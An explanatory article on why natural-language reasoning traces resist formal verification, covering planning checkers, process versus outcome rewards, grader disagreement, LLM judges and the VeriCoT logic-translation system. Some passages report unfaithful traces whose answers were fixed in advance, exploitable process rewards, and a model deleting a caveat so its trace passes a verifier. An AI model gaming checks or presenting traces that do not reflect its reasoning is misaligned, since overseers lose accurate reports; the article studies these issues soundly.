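# Why reasoning traces in natural language resist formal verification, and what small formal planning domains allow instead

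## What a reasoning trace is and what it takes to verify one

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model produces after it receives a question and before it gives its answer. The name is conventional, and the text may not record the computation inside the model. People read traces to decide how far to trust an answer or to find where a solution went wrong, and both uses depend on telling right steps from wrong ones. The strictest way to do this is formal verification, in which a program applies fixed rules to decide whether each step is right. No such program exists for most of the prose that language models write, but researchers have built them for some small artificial tasks.

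Three blocks, a, b and c, stand side by side on a table. A robot hand can move one block at a time, and the goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. In prose, a model might write:

> The tower has to go up from the bottom, so b should go onto c first. Then a can go on top of it, and the tower is finished.

*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) includes the same task among its training examples for language models, with every action and resulting state written out. The trace amounts to the table below, where a block is "clear" if nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it.

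| Step | Action | What must hold before | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick-up b | b clear and on the table, hand empty | hand holds b; a and c on the table and clear |
| 2 | stack b c | hand holds b, c clear | b on c; a and c on the table; a and b clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick-up a | a clear and on the table, hand empty | hand holds a; b on c; c on the table; b clear |
| 4 | stack a b | hand holds a, b clear | a on b; b on c; c on the table; a clear; hand empty |

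A program can check every cell of that table but very little of the prose. "It" might mean b or c. The opening clause gives a reason rather than a move, and no rule settles whether a trace needs such a reason, or whether a trace that never mentions picking anything up is incomplete. A human reader fills these gaps without noticing, and sometimes fills them wrongly. In a neighbouring example, Verma and colleagues explain why a different plan fails and then mention what they call the correct sequence: pick up a, stack it on b, pick up b, stack it on c. This reads well, but a checker would have rejected the third action at once because a is sitting on b by then.

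### How language models come to write traces

The simplest way to elicit a reasoning trace is to show the model some examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked solutions in the prompt before the question, and large models continued in the same style. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B achieved the best accuracy at the time on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes an earlier variant called "scratchpads", which contain intermediate computation and which their inventors used both in prompts and in further training.

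Developers can also train a model directly on triples of problem, trace and solution. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), which argues against treating such text as thought, lists three sources of traces: human annotators, classical solvers that print a record of their own operations, and other language models. Traces from language models usually need filtering. Some developers keep only those in which human labellers approved every step, while others keep any trace that ends in the right answer.

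Much of this training now uses reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program grades them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. The grade usually depends only on the final answer. This is called an outcome-only reward, and it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. For mathematics, the grader in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, extracts the answer from a marked box and compares it with the known one. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a related model, R1-Zero, was trained without worked examples and was rewarded only for accuracy and for following the required format.

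Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can grade answers, but they do not show which step caused a success or a failure. Process rewards instead score each step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as harder to collect and, if the designer specifies them badly, easier for a model to exploit.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often a single reward for the whole response is wrong for individual steps. They sampled 1,000 solutions to mathematical problems from Qwen3-8B, an open model by Alibaba, and had a language model judge each step separately. In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would have earned the same reward as the right ones. When the answer was wrong, 49.9% of the steps were right and would have been penalised along with the rest. The exact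 percentages deserve some caution because the judge was a language model, but whatever their true values, a reward based only on the answer applies no direct pressure towards correct steps.

### What a checker needs

A program that verifies traces needs a grammar to split the text into steps and reject whatever does not parse. It also needs a state, which is a complete description of the situation at each point, and a rule for each kind of step that specifies when the step is allowed and how it changes the state. Finally, it needs a test that the last state yields the answer. A notation has an explicit semantics when its rules give every well-formed step exactly one meaning and determine when that step is allowed.

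The planning problem is the simplest setting that has all of this. Planning, in artificial intelligence, is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Verma and colleagues define a problem by four components:

- P, a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "c is clear";
- A, a set of actions;
- s₀, the initial state, which is the set of facts true at the start;
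- G, the goal, a set of facts that must be true at the end.

Each action a consists of three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(a), the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). An action is applicable in state s if s contains all of pre(a), and the next state is then

s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

In step 2 of the table, the preconditions of "stack b c" are that the hand holds b and that c is clear. The action deletes both facts and adds three: b is on c, b is clear, and the hand is empty. All other facts stay the same. The syntax comes from the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for such problems.

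A plan is correct if every action is applicable when its turn comes and the final state contains G. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) expresses these rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Its function for running a plan applies each action whether or not the preconditions hold, so a separate test has to cover applicability. Without that test, the blocks plan "stack a b, stack b c" would be accepted even if the hand starts empty. Its effects add "a on b" and then "b on c", which satisfies the goal although the hand never lifted a block. The widely used plan validator VAL therefore works in two stages. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes how it first executes the plan action by action, checking preconditions, and then compares the final state with the goal.

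Verifying a trace doesn't require special symbols. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) wrote the steps of a path-finding algorithm as English sentences with fixed wording, one for adding a location to a list and one for closing a location. The fixed form of each sentence and the rule behind it were enough for them to build a checker.

### Correct, valid, faithful

Answer correctness and trace validity are easy to confuse. Answer correctness depends only on the final answer. A plan is correct if the hand can carry it out and doing so builds the tower, whatever text came before it. Trace validity depends on the steps in that text. A trace that goes from "pick-up b" straight to "pick-up a" is invalid because the hand is already holding b, even if the final plan is correct.

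A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and a reader cannot determine this from the trace alone. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested one aspect of faithfulness. They stopped the model at each point in its trace, forced an immediate answer, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full trace. The score is the average difference over all the cuts, and a score of zero means that the answer did not depend on the trace. After reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward, a small Qwen model scored below 0.1 on 18 of 40 tasks. On those tasks, its answer was in effect fixed before it wrote the trace, so even a trace without errors would have been unfaithful. A model can also rely on a trace that is wrong, as Nwadike, Iklassov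 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning*.

The kind of checker described above assesses only correctness and validity. These can combine in four ways, all of which occur in practice. The last column of the table below gives the counts for the mathematical solutions of Xie and colleagues, 997 of which fall into one of the four groups.

| Answer | Trace | Example with the blocks | Solutions in the maths sample |
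|---|---|---|---|
| correct | valid | all four steps, then the four-action plan | 194 |
| correct | invalid | the trace omits step 1, but the final plan includes it | 194 |
| wrong | valid | steps 1 and 2 only, then a two-action plan; a never leaves the table | 18 |
| wrong | invalid | "stack a b, stack b c" with an empty hand | 591 |

Half of the correct answers in that sample came with at least one wrong step, as did all but 18 of the 609 wrong answers. A wrong answer was therefore good evidence of a faulty trace, but a correct answer was hardly any evidence that the trace was sound. The standard is strict, since a single bad step makes the whole trace invalid even if the model corrects it later. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) includes such corrections in its model of reasoning, where a correct outcome may follow either from steps that were valid throughout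 or from an error and a recovery. A wrong answer can also follow valid steps when the model doesn't stop early. The model may write all four steps properly and then copy the plan out incorrectly, which the checker of Valmeekam and colleagues records as a mismatch between trace and plan.

### Why prose resists

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that the traces of large pretrained models are nearly impossible to verify formally because natural language is ambiguous and there is no clear ground truth. Ground truth for steps is an independent standard for judging whether an intermediate step is right. The answer key of a mathematics test does not provide one, because it covers only the final answers.

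The two obstacles are separate, because a step can be ambiguous even when there is a standard for checking each reading. "Then a can go on top of it" is ambiguous, but the rules of the blocks determine whether each reading is legal. The move is legal if "it" means b and illegal if "it" means c, because b is already on c.

Researchers can disagree about a reasoning step even when it is hard to misread. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) reports that one group of researchers annotated the sentence "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step in an explanation, while another group annotated it as unnecessary. More careful wording would not have resolved this, because they disagreed about what an explanation has to contain and had only their own judgment to go on. Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of prose into a formal language,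 has the same limit. It forces a choice between readings but does not supply the standard for a good step.

Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever the domain allows them, and treat a judge working from a list of criteria as a fallback that yields weaker evidence.

### Training from scratch

Formal notation removes both obstacles for the checker, but a pretrained model has still seen words like "clear" and "stack" in many other contexts. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names of the facts in block-stacking problems while keeping the states, rules and shortest plans the same. This makes no difference to a checker, but the language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model had evidently been drawing on the everyday meanings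 of the words, which appear nowhere in the rules. A pretrained model may also have seen the task itself before, which Valmeekam and colleagues could not rule out when they trained a pretrained Qwen model on mazes.

Training from scratch avoids this, because the model starts from random weights and learns only from a dataset whose contents are known. For their main experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues used the architecture of a small Qwen model without its learned weights and cut the vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained the model on mazes together with the step-by-step record of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. In that dataset, the token "close" appears only where A* has finished with a location and moved it to the list of visited ones. The checker applies the same rule that generated the data, so if the trained model produces "close" where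 A* never would, the checker can identify the exact step. The researchers can also change one property of the traces, train a new model and attribute the difference in results to that change. Nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial model with undisclosed training data.

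## Judging prose steps by hand or by model: DeepSeek-R1 on a planning puzzle

A planning problem can have exact rules while the text that a model writes about it follows none. Kambhampati and colleagues print an example, part of the trace that DeepSeek-R1 produced for a small puzzle. The goal is to get "object c to crave object a", and the actions have names like "feast" and "overcome". The preconditions and effects that the model lists for them are those of block stacking under other names:

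| In the puzzle | With blocks |
|---|---|
| feast d from c | lift d off c |
| succumb d | put d on the table |
| attack c | pick c up from the table |
| overcome c from a | put c on a |
| d craves c | d is on c |
| Province c | c is clear |
| Planet c | c is on the table |
| Harmony | the hand is empty |
| Pain c | the hand holds c |

At the start, d is on c, c is on the table and a is clear. The model's final plan has four actions: feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a. These mean that the hand lifts d off c, puts it down, picks up c and places it on a. A plan checker would accept this plan, so the answer is correct, but the trace is much harder to assess.

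### Which claims are still in force

The printed text mixes at least five kinds of sentence.

| Kind | Words from the trace | What a checker could do |
|---|---|---|
| State claim | "Pain c is true" | look it up, given the state that the sentence describes |
| Supposition | "So the plan would be", then four actions | run the plan, then work out which later sentences still assume it |
| Question | "maybe any, or a specific one?" | nothing, since the sentence asserts nothing |
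| Apparent retraction | "But wait" | find out what the model is withdrawing, if anything |
| Remark | "the initial conditions are a bit complex" | skip it |

Only claims about the state can be true or false under the rules of the puzzle, and checking one requires knowing which state it describes. "Province c" is false at the start because d lies on c, true after the first action, false after the third and true again after the fourth. Near the end of the trace, the model goes through its plan in numbered steps, so a reader can match each claim to a state, and the legible claims there are correct.

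The search that comes before a final plan has no such numbering. Suppose a model wrote: "Attack a first. Harmony is gone. Wait, start with d instead." A human reader concludes that the hand is empty again, because the attempt with a is over. But the reader has to guess where that attempt ended, because no word marks it. In a formal proof, an assumption has an explicit beginning and end, and whatever depends on it can't be used once the assumption ends.

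The word "wait" doesn't reliably show that R1 has withdrawn a claim. In its final check, R1 concludes that the fourth action is possible, writes "But wait", rechecks whether a is still clear, and finds that it is, so its conclusion stands. A program that deleted the preceding claim at every "wait" would delete a true one here, but if it ignored the word, it would elsewhere keep claims that R1 did withdraw.

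The question in the table causes a different problem because it is about the rules. It asks whether "attack" removes the Planet fact of one particular object or of any object. Until the model resolves this, every state it computes after an attack has two possible versions, and its trace may never show which one it used.

Testing only the final plan would leave the trace unjudged. Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that many readers look at parts of a trace, recognise phrases a person might use, and assume the rest is sound. Researchers who want better evidence split the trace into steps and have people or language models label each one.

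### Labels from human graders

In the best-known labelling scheme, from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a version of GPT-4 solved competition problems with one step per line, and human labellers marked each line positive, neutral or negative. Under the instructions, a step is positive if it is correct, easy to verify and brings the solution closer, and neutral if it is correct and easy to verify but makes no progress. Every other step is negative, including a correct calculation that is hard to check. Elsewhere the paper describes neutral as the label for ambiguous steps, and the researchers postponed deciding whether to count such steps as right or wrong.

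To qualify, a labeller had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

Lightman and colleagues used it to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the highest-scoring of 100 attempts had the right answer 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained only on final answers reached 63.8%, though with different training data. This is good evidence that the labels were useful, but weaker evidence that they were right, because the test checked only final answers and not steps.

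How much graders agree depends on what they have to decide. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had six annotators independently grade 18 model-written solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed only 43.4% of the time on which step contained the first error, or 64.3% when choices one step apart counted as agreement.

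The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning like R1's on the puzzle. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ruled that trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is. In the main study, they compared the physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. When both sets of labels identified a faulty step, they agreed on which step in 51.4% of cases, well above the 15.1% expected by chance but low for labels meant to serve as ground truth.

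Raw percentages can also flatter. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people went through 60 failed runs of AI agents and decided, for each of 17 kinds of error, whether it was present. They agreed on 86.8% of these decisions. A run rarely shows more than a few of the 17, however, so two people who mostly answered "no" would agree often without looking closely. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

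where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here κ was 0.472, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 75% of the decisions.

Graders agree more when they can compare each step with something definite. For *GRACE* (2026), annotators judged whether each step was faithful to a text supplied with the question. They reached κ = 0.82, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen traces on which language models disagreed. These steps were also prose, so prose alone can't explain the low agreement elsewhere. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) reports over 95% agreement on the position of errors, but only for traces that two language models had already labeled identically, which were presumably the easy ones.

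### Why steps have no answer key

A problem can usually be solved in many ways. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the final answer but withheld worked solutions, to avoid biasing them towards one approach. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), annotators instead compared each trace with a standard list of N steps and gave it 7 × M/N points if it covered M of them. Of 996 traces with correct answers, 66 had a process score of 3 or less, which the paper describes as a possible sign of lucky guesses. But a sound argument that took an unusual approach would also cover few of the listed steps.

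There is no agreed size for a step either. Lightman and colleagues avoided the issue by training their model to start a new line for each step. Other models may put a whole induction in one sentence, which receives a single label. Yeadon and colleagues found that the first error could often be defensibly placed at either of two adjacent steps.

Graders also disagree about skipped steps. The grading instructions in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) include a problem about the price of acorns. Under these instructions, a solution that goes straight from the $54,000 total to the price of $15 per acorn is faulty because it omits the division by 3,600, while a solution that writes out the division is acceptable. The shorter solution could pass under the rules of Lightman and colleagues, since a reader can quickly verify the price.

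An omission at the end of an argument is even harder to assign to a step. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that stops after nineteen steps, before reaching its conclusion. The paper's convention labels the last step as wrong, although that step only introduces the letter S for a sum, and such a definition cannot be false.

Some errors don't undermine the answer because the model later repairs them. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 solutions with a correct answer and a reasoning error. In eight of these, the model had repaired the error or made it in a branch it abandoned. The argument for the answer failed in only two. In one of those two, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model's argument was that an amplitude falls, and its answer, "down", happens to be correct for the frequency too.

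The rules for grading steps after an error also differ. The grading instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) allow a good step to correct an earlier mistake. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues told their graders to reject every step that relies on an error. If step 1 claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, graders must reject both steps, even though 3 + 5 is 8.

Finally, a step can be true but contribute nothing. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports an audit of step labels for a system that answers questions using a search engine. Agreement was high for steps that gave an answer (κ = 0.82), but close to chance for intermediate reasoning steps (κ = 0.12), which were judged on whether they added "new useful information". The rules of a subject do not determine whether a step is useful, because that depends on what a reader already knows and expects to need.

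Another problem from the instructions of Samineni and colleagues shows the combined effect of these differences. Five geckos eat six insects each, and three lizards eat twice as much as the geckos. How many insects do they eat altogether? One grader thinks each lizard eats twice as much as each gecko. Another thinks the lizards together eat twice as much as the geckos together, so the lizards eat 60 insects and the total is 90. The table shows how the two graders would mark the same solution.

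| Step | First grader | Second grader, each step on its own | Second grader, with the rule of Pandit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geckos: 5 × 6 = 30 | right | right | right |
| Lizards: 3 × 12 = 36 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Total: 30 + 36 = 66 | right | right | wrong |

Samineni and colleagues agree with the first grader and list the solution as error-free. But the second grader made no mistake, and the labels for the last step differ even between two columns based on the same reading of the problem.

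### Language models as judges

Human grading is slow. Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, written by three leading models of 2025, with 1,860 steps in total. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 graders, who took 90 minutes on average to grade one solution, and reviewers then spent another 63 minutes on it. Most studies therefore give at least part of the work to a language model.

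Weak judges tend to approve everything. In the tests by Pandit and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 98.4% of the correct steps but caught only 10.1% of the wrong ones. GPT-5, the best judge at the time, accepted 94.4% and caught 78.7%. A year later Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four newer commercial models on several benchmarks, with these results in per cent:

| Judge | All step labels in a proof right (LeanPRM-Bench) | Whole solution judged correctly (Hard2Verify) | First wrong step found (PRMBench) |
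|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 47.1 |

The middle column gives balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and on flawed solutions, so guessing scores 50. Comparing across a row is risky because the columns use different measures and problems. Other work also finds that locating an error is harder than labelling steps. According to *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest judge of tool-using agents labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in 65.8% of cases.

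The labels may explain part of the shortfall. All four commercial models disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench, including the one that ends by introducing S. A judge that approves all nineteen steps of that proof is scored as wrong, though many mathematicians would also approve each step and then add that the proof is unfinished.

More seriously, judges may not examine the steps at all. Yeadon and colleagues gave 237 physics solutions to eight language models. Without the correct answer, the best model, Claude Fable 5, flagged 72.6% of the flawed solutions and passed 96.1% of the clean ones. On average, the eight models named the exact faulty step in 26.1% of the flawed solutions. When given the correct answer, they caught many more errors in solutions with a wrong answer, but no more in the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

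The researchers then gave seven of the judges solutions with wrong answers and presented those answers as correct. Fable 5 flagged 19.2% of these solutions, down from 83.3% when it saw no reference answer. In the reverse test, the judges saw clean solutions alongside a wrong answer labeled as correct. They raised many new objections, 82.9% of which blamed an intermediate step rather than the conclusion. A detailed complaint about an intermediate step can therefore reflect little more than a mismatch between the final answer and the reference answer. A judge can reasonably rely on a reliable answer key, but a step label that depends on the key adds little independent information about the step.

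### Local coherence and global validity

Samineni and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning improves traces when it rewards only final answers. They trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, on GSM8K word problems using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and scores them against one another. Because they considered formal verification of such traces infeasible at scale, they measured what they call trace coherence instead.

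A trace is coherent if it contains no false premise, false rule, arithmetic error or wrongly formatted answer. To find these errors, GPT-4o translated each solution into first-order logic and tagged it. Coherence is a local property that requires only that the steps contain no visible mistakes, while validity, as Samineni and colleagues use the word, is global and requires that the steps together establish the answer. Every valid trace is coherent, but some coherent traces are not valid in this sense, such as the blocks trace that stops after two correct steps.

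On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of the traces were coherent after training, compared with 0% before. On problems that both models solved, up to 96% were coherent after training. Samineni and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves local coherence, but that this improvement does not guarantee validity.

The second half of that conclusion follows from the definitions, but the numbers support the first half less strongly than they appear to. The researchers counted coherence only for solutions with a correct answer, so the original model scored 0% on the problems it had failed, regardless of its traces. For the same reason, the figures don't measure whether coherence improved in wrong solutions. GPT-4o was also a weak judge, whose tags matched those of human annotators only 57.8% of the time on a test set in which half the solutions had no error. The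 gain on problems that both models solved is more informative, but it also depends on this judge.

### Classifying behaviour instead of correctness

Other researchers study what kinds of steps a trace contains rather than whether they are right. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), Marjanović, Patel and colleagues analysed the length, structure and content of R1's traces. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the study used a language model to pick out passages of particular types and looked for correlations between these and the accuracy of the answers. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues identified behaviours such as backtracking and self-verification in traces, then tried to induce them through training examples in the hope of better performance. Measuring these correlations or the effect of such training does not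 require judging whether a given step is valid.

People can often agree on such categories. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two annotators judged whether a model mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it had no solution, and their agreement on 100 traces was κ = 0.96. Finer distinctions are less reliable. *BiasTrace* (2026) compared a model judge with human annotators on labels for behaviours linked to biased answers. Agreement ranged from κ = 0.30 to 0.84 across the labels it kept, and it dropped two others because agreement was too low.

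High agreement on behaviour labels does not show that the labelled steps are correct. Most annotators would probably label the "But wait" passage in R1's puzzle trace as self-verification, since the model returns to a condition and confirms it. The label would be the same if the model had confirmed something false. Kambhampati and colleagues add that these analyses do not establish a direct connection between the story in the trace and the answer.

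### Training graders on imperfect labels

Defenders of step labels can reply that a grader need not learn from perfect data. The best recent support for this comes from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues. They had a language model write proofs with Lean code for each sentence, and Lean checked the code. When a piece of code failed, a second model classified the error as one in the mathematics or only in the code. The researchers kept the failures classified as mathematical, and marked the failing step and all later ones as wrong. This produced 152,005 step labels without human annotation.

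Many of the labels are doubtful. Claude Opus 5 audited 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 13 of the 30 in each class to be sound. Even so, training on this data raised the balanced accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on human-graded olympiad proofs from 53.8% to 66.4%. The same model reached 57.0% when trained on the human labels of PRM800K.

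So noisy labels can train a useful grader, at least when the noise is partly random and the dataset is large. But if the labels share a convention, more data only teaches the grader that convention more thoroughly. The new grader scored 8.1 points lower than its PRM800K counterpart on ProcessBench, a benchmark that counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that their stricter convention is the cause, but they have not tested this.

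The grader can also still be wrong about a particular step even if its average accuracy improves, and the practical gain so far is modest. When the grader chose among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, its choice was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random pick.

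## Translating everyday reasoning into logic: the VeriCoT system

Human and model graders judge a reasoning step by reading it. Autoformalisation translates the step into a logical formula, which a solver can test mechanically. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work on mathematics in 2018. It defines autoformalisation relative to an equivalence criterion, which specifies when a sentence and a formula mean the same thing. No program can apply such a criterion directly to ordinary English, so the paper pairs it with a computable approximation, the validation criterion. A formula can meet the validation criterion without meeting the equivalence criterion.

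Researchers who translate everyday reasoning into logic usually use first-order logic. It builds statements from predicates, such as Parent(y, x) for "y is a parent of x", using "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if, then" (→). It also has the quantifiers "for every x" (∀x) and "there is an x" (∃x). In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) use first-order logic to check reasoning traces about tax law, biomedicine and small sets of made-up rules. They describe their system, VeriCoT, as the first of its kind outside mathematics and code.

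### What a constraint solver does

A constraint solver takes a set of formulas and searches for a situation in which all of them are true. If it finds one, it returns "satisfiable" and can print the situation. If it proves that none exists, it returns "unsatisfiable". On hard formulas it may run out of time and return neither result. VeriCoT uses Z3, a solver that also handles arithmetic.

Let F be the statements established so far and G the formula for a new step. Two questions to the solver are enough to place G:

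- If F ∧ G is unsatisfiable, G contradicts F.
- If F ∧ ¬G is unsatisfiable, F entails G, which means that G must be true whenever F is.

If both are satisfiable, G is compatible with F but does not follow from it. Most steps in ordinary prose are like this because people leave out much of what they rely on.

### The loop

VeriCoT goes through a trace one step at a time.

1. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments, translates the step using the predicates from earlier steps. If these are not enough, it declares new ones and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, VeriCoT labels the step *untranslatable* and moves on.
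2. The solver tests whether the formula contradicts the established statements. If so, the label is *contradiction*.
3. The solver tests whether the established statements entail the formula. If so, the step passes.
4. Otherwise the language model proposes missing premises from the question, the source document or common sense, and translates them too. VeriCoT discards any that contradict the established statements, adds the rest and repeats the entailment test. If the step still does not follow, its label is *ungrounded*.
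5. Optionally, a language model judges the premises. It checks whether a premise attributed to the document is really there, and whether a common-sense premise is acceptable.

A trace passes only if every step does. VeriCoT then returns the formulas together with the premises in plain English, so a reader can see what the argument assumes.

### Charlie's benefits

Feng and colleagues illustrate the loop by asking whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies for benefits in 2023. Under the source document, a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies.

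| Step in the trace | Formula | Premise that VeriCoT adds |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | the same formula, from the question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | ∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x), from common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | ∀x: (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x) | the same rule with "< 21", from the document |
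| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | Qualifies(charlie) | none |

The logic is sound. Anyone who is at most 18 is also under 21, so the third step follows from the rule in the document, and the fourth follows from the first three. But translating the steps into logic involved several choices that the solver cannot check.

The formula has no predicate for "child". It requires only that the person is under 21 and lives with a parent. If the benefits office counts only unmarried dependants as children, a married 20-year-old who lives with her mother would qualify under the formula but not under the rule.

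The translation also drops the year from "qualifies". Suppose a later step correctly stated that Charlie does not qualify in 2030, when he is too old. With the existing predicate, that step would become ¬Qualifies(charlie), and VeriCoT would report a contradiction between two true statements. To avoid this, the language model would have to declare a new predicate that includes the year.

Even the first premise is doubtful, because the context Feng and colleagues print for the example includes the fact that Charlie lives with Bob, but not that Bob is his parent. Elsewhere, the comment beside a formula reads "charlie age <18", while the formula itself allows 18, which may well be Charlie's age. The solver ignores comments, but a person who checked the translation by reading them would wrongly think the formula excludes 18-year-olds.

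### A false step that contradicts nothing

Feng and colleagues add that if the trace had claimed "Charlie is at most 15", VeriCoT would report the step as inconsistent, because the common-sense premise contradicts it. Their own formulas do not support this. The premise gives

age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 2023 − 2005 = 18,

which is only an upper bound. An age of 15 satisfies both the premise and the false step, so there is no contradiction. An age of 18 satisfies the premise but not the step, so the step does not follow either. The correct label would be ungrounded.

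The mistake is easy to make. Anyone who knows that Charlie was born in 2005 knows that he was 17 or 18 in 2023, and reads this into the premise. The formula allows him to be three, or minus seven. A contradiction requires a lower bound as well, such as

age(x, y) ≥ y − birthYear(x) − 1,

which makes Charlie at least 17. Even then, the order of the loop matters. VeriCoT tests for contradiction before it looks for premises, so the lower bound would have to be there from an earlier step.

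The label matters because the system rejects a contradiction outright, but prompts the language model for supporting premises when a step merely fails to follow. The model could generate the premise that people are always at least three years younger than their birth year suggests. This is absurd, but it is consistent with everything established so far and entails the false step, so only the judge could stop the step from passing.

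One of the real failures that Feng and colleagues report shows the same difference between a false step and a contradictory one. In a puzzle about animals, the trace contains a step saying that the mouse eats the tiger and that "no other eating relationships exist". The quoted clause is false, since the rabbit also eats the dog in the puzzle. VeriCoT labelled the step ungrounded rather than contradictory because its premises did not yet include the fact about the rabbit. The trace's final answer was correct and did not depend on the false clause.

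### Rewriting a trace until it passes

Feng and colleagues also return the errors to the model and ask it to revise its trace. Two of their examples suggest caution about what it means when a revised trace passes verification.

In a tax case, the model wrote that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT labelled the step untranslatable because its logic cannot express possibility. The model deleted the remark and the trace passed. The answer was correct without it, but in another case such a caveat could be the most important sentence in the trace.

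The other example asks whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The premises limit what passes through these pores to 1,000 daltons and give therapeutic macromolecules a higher weight. VeriCoT therefore reported a contradiction with the trace's conclusion that these macromolecules can pass through. The revised trace relies instead on a particular pore, Cx43, which the source describes as permeable to macromolecules, and VeriCoT accepts it. But under the new formulas, Cx43 is a connexin hemichannel, at least one Cx43 channel exists, and every macromolecule can enter it. Together with the premises about weight, these formulas can be true only if no macromolecules exist. The conflict remains, but the solver accepts the formulas because none of them requires macromolecules to exist.

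Solvers can check for this kind of emptiness. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) tests whether the condition of an "if, then" requirement can ever be true given the background constraints. The same test on the full set of connexin formulas would have exposed the problem.

### How often traces pass

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on 400 questions from ProofWriter, a dataset of facts and rules in very simple English; 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ; and 367 tax-law questions from SARA. In the table below, the first figure is the percentage of traces that pass, and the second is what they call precision.

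| Method | ProofWriter | BioASQ | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCoT | 45.2 / 94.1 | 25.3 / 84.3 | 15.2 / 87.0 |
| VeriCoT without generated premises | 3.3 / 100 | 2.9 / 57.1 | 0.6 / 50.0 |
| Explanation-Refiner, an earlier system built around a theorem prover | 14.8 / 83.3 | 1.5 / 80.0 | 6.8 / 92.0 |
| Direct translation of all steps | 10.0 / 96.1 | 5.9 / 72.2 | 4.8 / 94.1 |

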